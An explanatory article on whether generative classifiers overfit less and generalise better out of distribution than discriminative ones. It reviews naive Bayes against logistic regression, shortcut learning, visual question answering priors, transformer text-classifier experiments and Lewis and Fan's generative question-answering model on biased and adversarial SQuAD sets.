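# Do generative models generalise better out of distribution than discriminative ones?

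## The two kinds of model and what the hypothesis claims

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" or "cat" to a photograph. It learns from a training set of inputs that people have already labelled. A discriminative model directly learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely an input is under each label, and p(y), how common each label is. It then picks the label for which the product of the two is highest.

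A long-standing hypothesis holds that generative models overfit less than discriminative ones and therefore lose less accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Several of these terms, including "generative" and "overfit", have more than one meaning.

### Two routes to the same label

*Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2024) textbook on language processing, illustrates the difference with dogs and cats. A generative classifier has to learn what dogs and cats look like, well enough in principle to draw one. It classifies a new photograph by which of the two descriptions fits better. A discriminative classifier only has to learn something that distinguishes them. If all the dogs in the training photographs wear collars and none of the cats do, the collar is enough to tell them apart, and the classifier may learn almost nothing else about either animal.

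Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the input. It is the same for every label, so a classifier that only has to pick the most probable label can ignore it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*).

Suppose the training set contains 100 photographs, 60 of dogs and 40 of cats, and the only feature is whether the animal wears a collar. Forty-five of the dogs and ten of the cats wear one. A new photograph shows an animal with a collar.

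The discriminative calculation uses the 55 collared animals. Forty-five of them are dogs, so p(dog|collar) = 45/55, about 0.82, and the prediction is "dog".

The generative route starts from each kind of animal. For dogs, p(collar|dog) = 45/60 = 0.75 and p(dog) = 0.6, so the product is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. For cats, p(collar|cat) = 10/40 = 0.25 and p(cat) = 0.4, so the product is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The product is higher for "dog". Dividing 0.45 by the sum of the two products, 0.55, gives 0.82 again.

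With one feature and a complete table of counts, the two routes must agree, because they divide up the same table in different ways. But a real photograph has many thousands of pixel values, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so both kinds of model must approximate. The discriminative model fits whatever separates the labels, while the generative classifier fits the whole input, including much that has no bearing on the label.

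Ng and Jordan, in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice against this extra work, which is to solve the classification problem directly and never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. (They define a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability p(x,y), which is the same definition because p(x,y) = p(x|y)p(y).) But they also show that a generative classifier can need far fewer examples to approach its best accuracy, even when that accuracy is lower than a discriminative classifier's best. Discriminative classifiers still became the usual choice, partly because there were no good models of whole images and texts. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classifiers back to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and argue that they deserve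 another look now that such models exist. Their examples are language models and diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step.

### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection of data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This is called in-distribution testing because the test examples, though new, come from the same source in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from a source that differs systematically from the training source.

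Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which data can shift. In a subpopulation shift, a group that was rare in training matters more at test time. For example, one set of celebrity portraits contains very few blond men, so a model trained on it to recognise blond hair can do fairly well by recognising women instead. In a domain shift, the test data come from a new source. A model might be trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth.

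*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show why the second kind of test is necessary. The task is to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. A model could solve the problem using shape, position or the number of white pixels. All three rules pass an in-distribution test, because the random split preserves these patterns. The position rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the pixel count fails when their sizes vary. Shape is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label and continues to do so when the data change. Position is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which goes with the label in the training data without determining it.

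Using Bayes' rule does not by itself protect a classifier against a shift. Suppose the animals in the collar example are now in a shelter with 20 dogs and 80 cats, and each species wears collars as often as before. Fifteen dogs and twenty cats have collars, so the better guess for a collared animal is "cat", but both models still predict "dog". Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct either model, by replacing p(y) in the generative classifier or rescaling the output of the discriminative one, but neither model adjusts without that information. If generative classifiers have an advantage under unknown shifts, it has to come from what their training makes them learn about x.

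### Two senses of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it fits accidental features of the training examples, such as a speck of dust on one cat photograph. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe this as modelling "noisy factors that just accidentally correlate with the class". This kind of overfitting can be detected without changing the data source, because accuracy is high on the training set and lower on an in-distribution test set.

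The other sense concerns patterns that run through the entire dataset. If the cows in a collection stand on grass, they do so in the test portion as well, and a model that recognises grass will score well on both. It will fail only on cows photographed somewhere else, such as on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues call features that fail on an in-distribution test "overfitting features" and those that fail only out of distribution "shortcut features". Other researchers use the terms less strictly. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, write of models that "overfit to superficial biases in datasets", which is the second sense, and Li and colleagues use the word in both senses. More data from the same source dilutes accidental patterns, but it doesn't remove the shortcut, because the new cows also stand on grass.

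The two kinds can also work together. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on images where the background usually matches the animal, for instance in nine out of ten. The background is easy to learn, so the model learns it first and gets the exceptions wrong. Without noise specific to each image, the model can reduce the remaining error only by learning what the animals look like. With enough such noise, it can instead memorise each exception by its stray pixels. Training error then falls to zero, and training no longer pushes the model to learn about the animals. The paper proves, for a linear classifier under idealised assumptions, that predictions on new examples then follow the background.

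This gives the hypothesis a possible mechanism, since a model that memorised less would have one fewer way to keep relying on a shortcut. But the proof concerns discriminative training, so it doesn't show whether generative classifiers memorise less.

### Visual question answering

Much of the argument over the hypothesis has taken place in visual question answering. The program receives an image and a question in ordinary language, and returns a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its standard form. They collected three questions for each image and ten human answers for each question, and scored a program's answer by counting how many of the ten people gave the same one:

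accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer gets full marks if it matches the answers of at least three people. The scoring program first converts everything to lower case, writes numbers as digits and removes punctuation and articles, and then requires an exact match. Suppose six people call a wall "white", three "tan" and one "off-white". "White" and "tan" each score 1, "off-white" scores one third, and "cream" scores 0, even if it is a reasonable answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues chose exact matching partly because about 89% of the answers are single words, and partly because softer measures of similarity tend to group words that a scorer must distinguish, such as "left" and "right". Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, instead give the formula as 0.3 times the count, capped at 1, so three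 matches score 0.9. Datasets with a single reference answer mark each response right or wrong.

The task is useful for testing the hypothesis because a model can often succeed without the image. Lewis and Fan's example is the question "What colour is the grass?" A model that relies on a stored pairing of "grass" with "green" will usually be right, with or without the image, but it will answer incorrectly when shown a photograph of a parched lawn.

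An answer prior is how often each answer occurs, overall or for one type of question, regardless of the image. These priors are strong in the original VQA dataset. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. People wrote the questions while looking at the images, and they seldom asked about things that were not there.

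Goyal and colleagues also point out that balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not remove the problem. "Yes" and "no" could each make up half of all answers while "yes" remained correct for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock". A model needs the image only if the answers vary within each kind of question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) uses the same observation to set a standard for models: one that relies on the image should recognise black even if "white" was the most common answer to colour questions in training.

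### Two meanings of "generative"

Visual question answering also brings a second use of the word "generative", and the two are easy to confuse.

Many visual question answering systems are answer-classifying models, which treat each frequent training answer as a label and choose among them. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues use a list of 3,129 answers for VQAv2, the most commonly used dataset. An answer-generating model has no such list and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Papers on visual question answering usually call answer-classifying models "discriminative" and answer-generating models "generative".

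By the classical definition both are discriminative. The answer-generating model learns

p(answer | image, question) = p(first token | image, question) × p(second token | image, question, first token) × …

and every factor on the right predicts part of the label from the input. Jurafsky and Martin make the underlying point about language models in general: choosing the next word is itself a classification, with one class per word. Writing the answer out strings several such classifications together. At no point does the training require the model to account for the question or the image.

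Lewis and Fan's model does meet the classical definition, at least for part of its input. It learns the probability of each answer given the image, and the probability of the question given the image and the answer. To respond, it searches for the answer that maximises the product of these two probabilities. Both are conditioned on the image, so the model is generative for questions but not for images.

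| Model | What it learns | Usual name in visual question answering | Classical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-classifying | Probability of each listed answer, given image and question | Discriminative | Discriminative |
| Answer-generating | Probability of each answer token, given image, question and earlier tokens | Generative | Discriminative |
| Question-modelling, as in Lewis and Fan | Probability of the question, given image and answer, plus an answer prior | Generative | Generative |

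A model that generates its answers has an advantage over one that chooses from a list, but this is because it can produce answers that were rare or absent in the training data, not because it models the input.

### The hypothesis as three claims

The argument for generative classifiers is based on how the two kinds of model are trained. Geirhos and colleagues observe that discriminative learning uses any feature that is enough to separate the labels in a given dataset. Lewis and Fan add that its loss, the error that training reduces, flattens out once one clue makes the answer likely. A generative classifier must still account for the rest of the input. The idea that generative classifiers do better in difficult conditions predates today's models. *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which they did so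 when training data were scarce, noisy or imbalanced.

The hypothesis contains three claims:

1. Generative training overfits less than discriminative training.
2. Generative models lose less accuracy out of distribution.
3. The first claim explains the second.

Claim 1 is not obvious, because a model of whole inputs has far more to fit, and so more to memorise. Lewis and Fan warn that their model can overfit to the wording of questions and ignore the link to the answer, so they add a discriminative stage at the end of training. The claim may also hold for memorised noise but not for dataset-wide patterns, or the reverse.

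Claim 2 could fail even if claim 1 held for noise, because a model of everything in a cow photograph also models the grass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning both core and spurious features does not determine how much weight each gets. For a cow on sand, the sand lowers the probability of the image under "cow" and the animal's shape lowers it under "camel", and the prediction depends on which reduction is larger.

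Claim 2 is commonly measured by the generalisation gap, which is the accuracy of a model trained on data matching the test set, minus the accuracy on the same test set of a version trained elsewhere. A poor model can have a small gap because its accuracy is low even with matching training data. A model that falls from 40% to 35% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 70% to 55%, but few people would choose it. Effective robustness is a stricter measure of whether a model does better out of distribution than other models' results would predict from its in-distribution accuracy.

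Claim 3 is the hardest to establish, because a smaller loss can have other causes. If an answer-generating model beats an answer-classifying one on a new dataset, the reason may be that the correct answers were missing from the classifier's list, which has nothing to do with overfitting. The two models may also differ in size or in the data they saw before training on the task. To support claim 3, a study would have to measure overfitting separately and show that the advantage out of distribution shrinks when the difference in overfitting does.

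## Naive Bayes against logistic regression: the small-sample advantage

The best-known theoretical argument for generative classifiers is about how many training examples they need. Ng and Jordan compared two simple classifiers, naive Bayes (generative) and logistic regression (discriminative). Both choose a label using the same kind of formula and differ only in how they fit its parameters.

### One formula, fitted in two ways

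Suppose each input has n features that are either present (1) or absent (0), and the label is "dog" or "cat". A complete model of p(x|y) would need a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of features. Naive Bayes avoids this by assuming that the features are independent within each label. The probability of an input is then the product of the probabilities of its features, and training consists of counting how often each feature occurs among the dogs and among the cats.

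It is convenient to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

score(x) = log [p(dog) / p(cat)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ|dog) / p(xᵢ|cat)]

The prediction is "dog" if the score is positive. In the collar example, 75% of dogs and 25% of cats wear a collar, so a collar adds log 3, about 1.1, to the score, and a bare neck subtracts the same amount. Since every feature contributes one of two fixed amounts, the score is equal to a constant plus a weight for each feature that is present:

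score(x) = θ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Logistic regression uses this formula too, and turns the score into a probability with p(dog|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). But it adjusts all the weights together to make the training labels as probable as possible given the inputs, instead of counting features label by label. Ng and Jordan call two models related in this way a generative-discriminative pair. Because both can represent the same rules, any difference in accuracy comes from how they are trained.

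The difference matters when features are not independent. Suppose every collar carries a name tag, and the tag is a second feature. The tag adds no information, but naive Bayes counts it as further evidence. Suppose also that pointed ears are five times as common in cats as in dogs, whether or not they wear collars. If there are 60 dogs for every 40 cats, an animal with a collar, a tag and pointed ears has true odds of being a dog of 1.5 × 3 ÷ 5, or 0.9 to 1, so "cat" is the better guess. Naive Bayes multiplies by 3 for the collar and again for the tag, gets 2.7 to 1 and predicts "dog". More data would not help, because its counts are already right. Logistic regression can avoid the error by dividing the weight between collar and tag.

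This is why the limiting error of logistic regression (its error with unlimited training data) is no higher than that of naive Bayes. Logistic regression converges on the best rule that the formula can express, while naive Bayes converges on a rule of the same form that may or may not be the best. Ng and Jordan prove this for a simplified version of logistic regression that directly minimises the number of training mistakes, unlike the version people use in practice.

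### Why counting takes fewer examples

Naive Bayes has the advantage that it can approach its limiting error with fewer training examples. Logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n, the number of features, to come within a fixed distance of its own limiting error. Under certain conditions, naive Bayes needs only a number proportional to the logarithm of n.

Logistic regression needs more training examples than naive Bayes because it chooses its n weights jointly. A rule with n weights can usually fit any labelling of about n examples, even a random one, so a perfect score on a training set of that size is weak evidence that the rule will classify new examples correctly.

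Naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, from a simple frequency. With m examples of a label, the chance that one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). There are 2n estimates, one per feature and label, so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 2n times that bound. The bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, so a modest increase in m makes up for a huge increase in n. With 100 features, about 450 examples of each label are enough to be 95% sure that all the estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. With 10,000 features the number is about 680, and with a million it is about 910.

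Good estimates can still give poor predictions, because the score adds up n terms and their errors can add up too. Ng and Jordan therefore need further assumptions. Neither label can be very rare, and no feature can be almost always present or almost always absent under either label. At least a fixed fraction of the features must also carry information about the label, so the logarithmic result may fail if only ten features out of a million matter. Under these assumptions, the typical score grows in proportion to n, and small errors in the estimates change the prediction only for inputs whose scores lie near zero. Such inputs must also be uncommon, which is true if the features are independent within each label and can be true if they are moderately dependent.

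The proof also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. It therefore supports the first claim of the hypothesis, that generative training overfits less, only for these simple models and only for patterns that appear by chance in the training data. Naive Bayes is still vulnerable to shortcuts, because it learns a weight for the grass behind the cows as quickly as for any other informative feature. Li and colleagues added a spurious feature to the data for a similar pair of models and found that either model could do better out of distribution.

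### Crossing learning curves

If the error of naive Bayes levels off sooner than that of logistic regression, but at a higher level, naive Bayes should do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Ng and Jordan looked for these two regimes in 15 datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, with tasks such as telling handwritten zeros from ones and predicting whether a Boston house price was above the median. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random splits of the data.

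The curves mostly behaved as predicted. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes, which Ng and Jordan attributed mainly to datasets too small to show the later part of the curve. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, count six such cases among the 15, and one of those datasets has only 24 examples.

Xue and Titterington also repeated the experiments. They found both regimes in all eight datasets with continuous features, but in only three of the seven with discrete ones. They then generated 16 artificial datasets. Where the data matched the generative model's assumptions, the generative model did at least as well as logistic regression at every sample size they tried, so logistic regression never overtook it. Where the data departed strongly from those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, and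 there was no convincing sign of an early advantage for the generative model. These datasets are a weak test of the theorem because each had only two features, and n and log n differ little when n is that small. But they do show that the crossing does not always occur. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice of model should depend on how confident one is in the assumed form of p(x,y) compared with that of p(y|x).

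The statistician Bradley Efron had made a similar comparison in 1975. His generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which describes the inputs under each label by a bell-shaped normal distribution, with the same spread for both labels. Lee and Wang explain in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that Efron assumed the data have this form and compared how quickly each method's error falls towards the lowest achievable error. Logistic regression typically needed 1.5 to 2 times as many examples as linear discriminant analysis to do equally well.

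That is a much smaller advantage than the one Ng and Jordan found. They point out that Efron's generative model also estimates how the features vary together, which alone takes a number of examples proportional to n. Efron's error curves don't cross, because when the generative model's assumptions are true, its error with unlimited data is no higher than logistic regression's. Lee and Wang extend the analysis to other discriminative methods and find that most of them are also less efficient than linear discriminant analysis when its assumptions hold.

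### From simple features to neural networks

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, brought the theory closer to current practice. They proved the same contrast between log n and n for any fixed number of labels, and for logistic regression with its usual training loss. Their proof also assumes that a linear rule can come close to the lowest achievable loss, which is plausible when the features come from a large neural network already trained to represent images.

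The experiments used seven pretrained networks and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories. Each network stayed fixed, and only a naive Bayes or logistic regression classifier was trained on its outputs. Naive Bayes needed fewer training examples to approach its limiting error in every setting, but in only half of the settings did it do better with few examples and logistic regression do better with more. Naive Bayes can approach its limit faster and still have no small-sample advantage if that limit is too high. The switch from one classifier to the other was more common with networks trained on labelled or captioned images than with those trained on images alone.

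The original experiments used logistic regression without the usual penalty on large weights. Such a penalty reduces overfitting, so leaving it out could have exaggerated the lead of naive Bayes. Zheng and colleagues included one and still saw crossings, but they tuned it on the full training sets, and a small training set may need a stronger penalty.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, went further and trained entire networks from scratch. All were transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and the task was to label texts, for example by topic or sentiment. They compared five kinds of model:

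- **Encoder.** This is the discriminative model, built like the language model BERT. It takes in the text and outputs a probability for each label.
- **Label-first autoregressive model.** This is a generative classifier in the strict sense, built like GPT-2. It learns to predict a text token by token after seeing its label. To classify a text, it tries each label in turn and picks the one that makes the text most probable. (This leaves out p(y), which amounts to treating all labels as equally common.)
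- **Label-last autoregressive model.** This has the same architecture, but the label comes after the text, so the model predicts the label from the text.
- **Masked language model.** It learns to fill in hidden tokens, and classifies by filling in a hidden label.
- **Diffusion model.** It learns to restore texts in which some or all of the tokens are masked, and also classifies by restoring a hidden label.

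Kasa and colleagues count the diffusion model as generative and call the label-last and masked models "pseudo-generative". All three learn about the text as well as the label, but they classify by predicting the label from the text, as a discriminative model does.

The study used nine datasets and networks with 1, 6 and 12 layers. It trained them on sets of six sizes, doubling from 128 to 4,096 texts, and on the full data, which ranged from 6,920 to 120,000 texts. It repeated each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 experiments.

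The two regimes depended on the size of the network. They did not appear with one layer, where every model was close to random guessing on small training sets and only the encoder improved as the data grew. With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets for all nine datasets, and the encoder overtook it on larger ones. With 12 layers, both the diffusion model and the label-first model beat the encoder on small training sets, and their lead shrank as the data grew. On the full data, the best 12-layer model was the masked language model rather than the encoder.

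The encoder may have done poorly on small training sets partly because it trained too little. It made 30 passes through its training set, which for 128 texts in batches of 32 is only 120 updates, while the diffusion model received 200,000. The two autoregressive models are easier to compare, because they share an architecture and a training procedure and differ only in the position of the label. The label-first model was generally better on small training sets and the label-last model on large ones, which is the pattern Ng and Jordan found.

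### Noisy text and reliable probabilities

Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts, either by dropping tokens at random or by replacing them with random ones. This is a mild out-of-distribution test, because the models had trained on clean text. The table gives the share of damaged tokens at which a model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, fell by 10%. Higher numbers mean a more robust model. All the models had trained on the full data.

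| Model | 6 layers, dropped | 6 layers, replaced | 12 layers, dropped | 12 layers, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 47.8% | 37.8% | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Label-first autoregressive | 46.7% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Label-last autoregressive | 51.1% | 21.1% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Masked language model | 46.7% | 32.2% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 34.4% | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The diffusion model was the most robust in three of the four columns, but this only weakly supports the hypothesis because the model was trained to restore damaged text, a task close to the test. The label-first model, the only strict generative classifier of the five, was less robust than the encoder in all four columns.

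The study also measured calibration. When a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability to its answers, about 80% of them are correct. On a dataset of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size, while the masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. With 12 layers and little data, the label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues could not measure the diffusion model's calibration because it gave only all-or-nothing outputs. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

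### When only the label frequencies change

None of this gives a reason to expect generative classifiers to do better on data from a new source. We might expect them to when the labels become more or less common but p(x|y) stays the same, as in the shelter example, because a generative classifier then needs only a new p(y).

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on 500 patients with flu and 500 with colds. Fever occurs in 80% of the flu patients and 20% of the cold patients. For a new patient with a fever, the classifier multiplies each illness's fever rate by its share of patients, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for flu and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a cold, so the probability of flu is 80%. In summer, only 5% of the patients have flu and the rest have colds. If each illness causes fever as often as before, the products become 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The probability of flu falls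 to 0.04/0.23, about 17%, and the prediction changes to "cold".

The reply is that rescaling a discriminative model's output has the same effect. A logistic regression trained on these records also gives a feverish patient an 80% probability of flu, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its score is the logarithm of those odds, and Xue and Titterington write it as a sum of two parts:

log [p(flu|x) / p(cold|x)] = log [p(flu) / p(cold)] + log [p(x|flu) / p(x|cold)]

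Only the first part on the right, the ratio of flu to colds, has changed. It was 1 to 1 in the training data and is now 1 to 19. Dividing the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 19 gives about 0.21 to 1, which is again a probability of 17%. In logistic regression, this adjustment changes only the constant θ and none of the weights. It also works for a neural network, as long as the network's probabilities are accurate.

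So the generative classifier has no advantage in principle here, and in practice the result depends on which model gives more accurate probabilities. Naive Bayes can give poor ones. Suppose the clinic records a fever twice, once as a thermometer reading and once as a hot forehead. Naive Bayes counts the fever twice, so it starts from odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and after the correction it puts the probability of flu at 46% instead of 17%. In the experiments of Kasa and colleagues, the encoder is well calibrated and would suit this correction, but the diffusion model's outputs are all-or-nothing, so rescaling would not change them. The correction also requires knowing the new frequencies, which matters for VQA-CP, a visual question answering test that deliberately changes how common each answer is.

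The argument fails when p(x|y) itself changes, for example if a new strain of flu causes fever less often, or if cows that used to stand on grass now appear on beaches. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested text classifiers on such a change by rewriting film-review sentences in either youth slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, while in the test set the style was random. A label-first GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, against about 27% for BERT. When the task was to detect toxicity in real online comments, with groups that depended on the identities mentioned, the pretrained versions scored 33% and 45% respectively.

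GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than their training objective, but a comparison of two small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data gave the same ordering. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the cow on sand, that Shakespearean style makes a sentence improbable under the label "positive", however favourable its content.

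## Question answering by explaining the question: Lewis and Fan, 2019

Most of the classifiers compared so far choose among a few labels. Lewis and Fan took the generative approach to question answering, where a single paragraph can contain thousands of possible answers. They object to discriminative training because its loss flattens out, or saturates, once one clue makes the answer likely.

### When the loss saturates

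A discriminative model gives each possible answer a score s and turns the scores into probabilities p = e^s / Σ e^s′, summing over all the answers. Its loss on an example is −log p for the right answer, which equals −s + log Σ e^s′. Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and the gradient with respect to the right answer's score is p − 1. The size of this gradient falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the example then pushes the score up only a fiftieth as hard.

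How the model reached 0.99 makes no difference. If the word "grass" alone makes "green" nearly certain, further training on photographs of green lawns teaches the model almost nothing about using the image. Photographs of brown lawns still produce large gradients, but the training set may contain only a few, and the model can memorise those.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of it for a simplified network with two labels and two features that appear together in some examples. Strengthening the dominant feature makes the trained network respond less to the other one. In a small demonstration, shifting the training points slightly made it possible to separate two classes by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored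 vertical position, and neither longer training nor the usual remedies for overfitting changed that.

The same paper points out that starvation can also help when the dominant feature still works on the test data, because a network that doesn't use the weaker features has fewer ways to overfit. So the saturation argument concerns shortcuts found throughout a dataset, and it gives no reason to expect generative models to memorise less noise.

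A model that has to generate the question can still learn from an example whose answer is obvious, because the question's wording is harder to predict. Suppose it has produced "What colour is the" and the next word is "grass". Without the image, it might give "grass" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.95. If it recognises that the photograph shows grass, a dog and a fence, the probability might rise to 0.3 and the loss fall to 1.2. Li and colleagues later measured gradients in two text classifiers and found that they faded in the discriminative one but not in the generative one.

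However, training a model to recognise grass does not necessarily train it to check the grass's colour. Facebook AI's (2019) summary of the work explains that the model is more likely to generate the question about grass if the answer is "green" than if it is "blue". A model could learn this by associating "green" with "grass", as a discriminative model could. Photographs with several objects should give it a stronger incentive to check colours. If the grass is green and the dog is brown, the answer "brown" makes "dog" the more likely word in the question, so matching colours to objects improves the model's predictions. Lewis and Fan trained no model on photographs, so they did not test whether this incentive is enough for a model to answer correctly when shown a parched lawn.

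### From the question back to the answer

Their model, GQA, receives a context c, which is either a paragraph or an image. It learns the joint probability of the question q and the answer a by minimising this loss:

−log p(a|c) − Σ log p(qₜ | a, c, q₁ … qₜ₋₁)

The first term trains an answer prior, which depends on the context but not on the question. For a paragraph, the prior scores every phrase by its first and last words and its length. For an image, it gives a probability to each answer on a fixed list.

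The second term trains the question decoder, which predicts each word qₜ of the question from the answer, the context and the words before it. At each step, it computes which parts of the paragraph or image are most relevant to the next word. When the context is a paragraph, the decoder can also copy words from it, which helps with unusual names.

Up to this point the decoder has received only correct answers, so a second stage trains it to tell them from wrong ones. For each question, this stage takes the set A of the 100 answers that the prior ranks highest and minimises

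−log [ p(q|a,c) p(a|c) / Σ p(q|a′,c) p(a′|c) ]

where the sum runs over every answer a′ in A. This is a discriminative loss, computed through Bayes' rule, and it saturates like any other. GQA is therefore a hybrid, and the case for it depends on what the generative stage has taught the model before the discriminative one begins.

To answer a question, GQA looks for the answer that maximises p(q|a,c) p(a|c). Suppose an image shows a red ball on green grass, and the prior gives "green" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.2. The question is "What colour is the ball?" The first four words are about equally likely under either answer, so only "ball" matters. If "ball" has a probability of 0.6 given "red" and 0.02 given "green", the products are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "red" and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for "green". The model answers "red", although "green" had the higher prior probability.

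### Training on biased questions

The main experiments use SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are phrases from those paragraphs. With ordinary training and test data, GQA's answer exactly matched a reference answer for 77.1% of the test questions. The best discriminative model in the comparison reached 79.5%.

Lewis and Fan then built training sets that contain a deliberate shortcut. In one, every answer is a person and the paragraph names only one person. For example, a paragraph about the filming of a James Bond film in Mexico City mentions a single producer, Michael G. Wilson. The question asks which producer would not confirm that the film had been changed to suit the Mexican authorities, but a model can answer it by finding the only name. In the matching validation set, each paragraph names several people, so the model has to use the rest of the question.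 They did the same for numbers and dates. Each training and validation set contains roughly 1,000 questions.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches. BiDAF and QANet are discriminative models. The methods in the first, second and fifth rows ignore the question.

| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer of the right type | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| First answer of the right type | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
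| BiDAF | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| GQA, answer prior only | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| GQA | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The discriminative models did little better than choosing the first answer of the right type, which suggests that they had learned little beyond the shortcut. GQA's prior alone, which ignores the question, beat both models on numbers and people and scored between them on dates. Adding the question decoder raised the score by 21 to 29 points, so the gain came from using the question, as the argument implies.

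These large differences could have causes other than the training loss. GQA has a different architecture from BiDAF and QANet, and it starts from word representations that a language model had learned from other Wikipedia text. Such representations can improve scores considerably. On ordinary SQuAD, BiDAF scored 77.3 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer, while a version with pretrained representations and an extra attention layer scored 85.8. The biased-training test included only the plain version. Lewis and Fan also replaced some words in GQA's questions with similar ones from the paragraph, to make the questions easier to generate.

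The experiment also lacks a control trained on data without the shortcut. Generative classifiers can do better on small training sets even when there is no shortcut, and this training set had only 1,000 questions. If GQA were also 20 points ahead after training on 1,000 ordinary questions, its lead would be a small-sample advantage and little evidence of resistance to bias.

### Distracting sentences and longer documents

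For a second test, Lewis and Fan trained on ordinary SQuAD data and tested on two adversarial sets from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Each set adds to the paragraph a sentence that nearly answers the question. AddSent tries up to five altered examples for each question and counts the worst result, while AddOneSent tries only one. People also make more mistakes on these sets, but their F1 score falls by only 13.1 points on AddSent and 3.4 on AddOneSent.

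In one example, the paragraph describes gravity on Earth and the added sentence describes how fast objects fall on Mars. A discriminative model may ignore the word "Earth" in the question if the rest of the question was usually enough to find the answer in training. GQA has to assign that word a probability, which is low if the answer comes from the sentence about Mars.

The table sets the adversarial F1 scores beside those on the ordinary SQuAD development set.

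| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | Drop, AddSent | Drop, AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.3 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 43.0 | 31.6 |
| RaSOR | 74.9 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 35.4 | 25.4 |
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.3 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 39.7 | 30.3 |
| GQA | 83.7 | 47.3 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 25.9 |

GQA had the highest adversarial scores, but it led the best discriminative model by only 0.7 points on AddSent and 1.8 on AddOneSent. (Lewis and Fan report an improvement of up to 2.1 points, which is the margin over QANet.) RaSOR, an older discriminative model, had slightly smaller drops than GQA, though from a lower starting point. GQA compares more favourably with the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, scoring 2.6 points lower on ordinary questions but higher on adversarial ones. That pattern is consistent with effective robustness, but a handful of unrelated architectures is too few to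 establish a trend.

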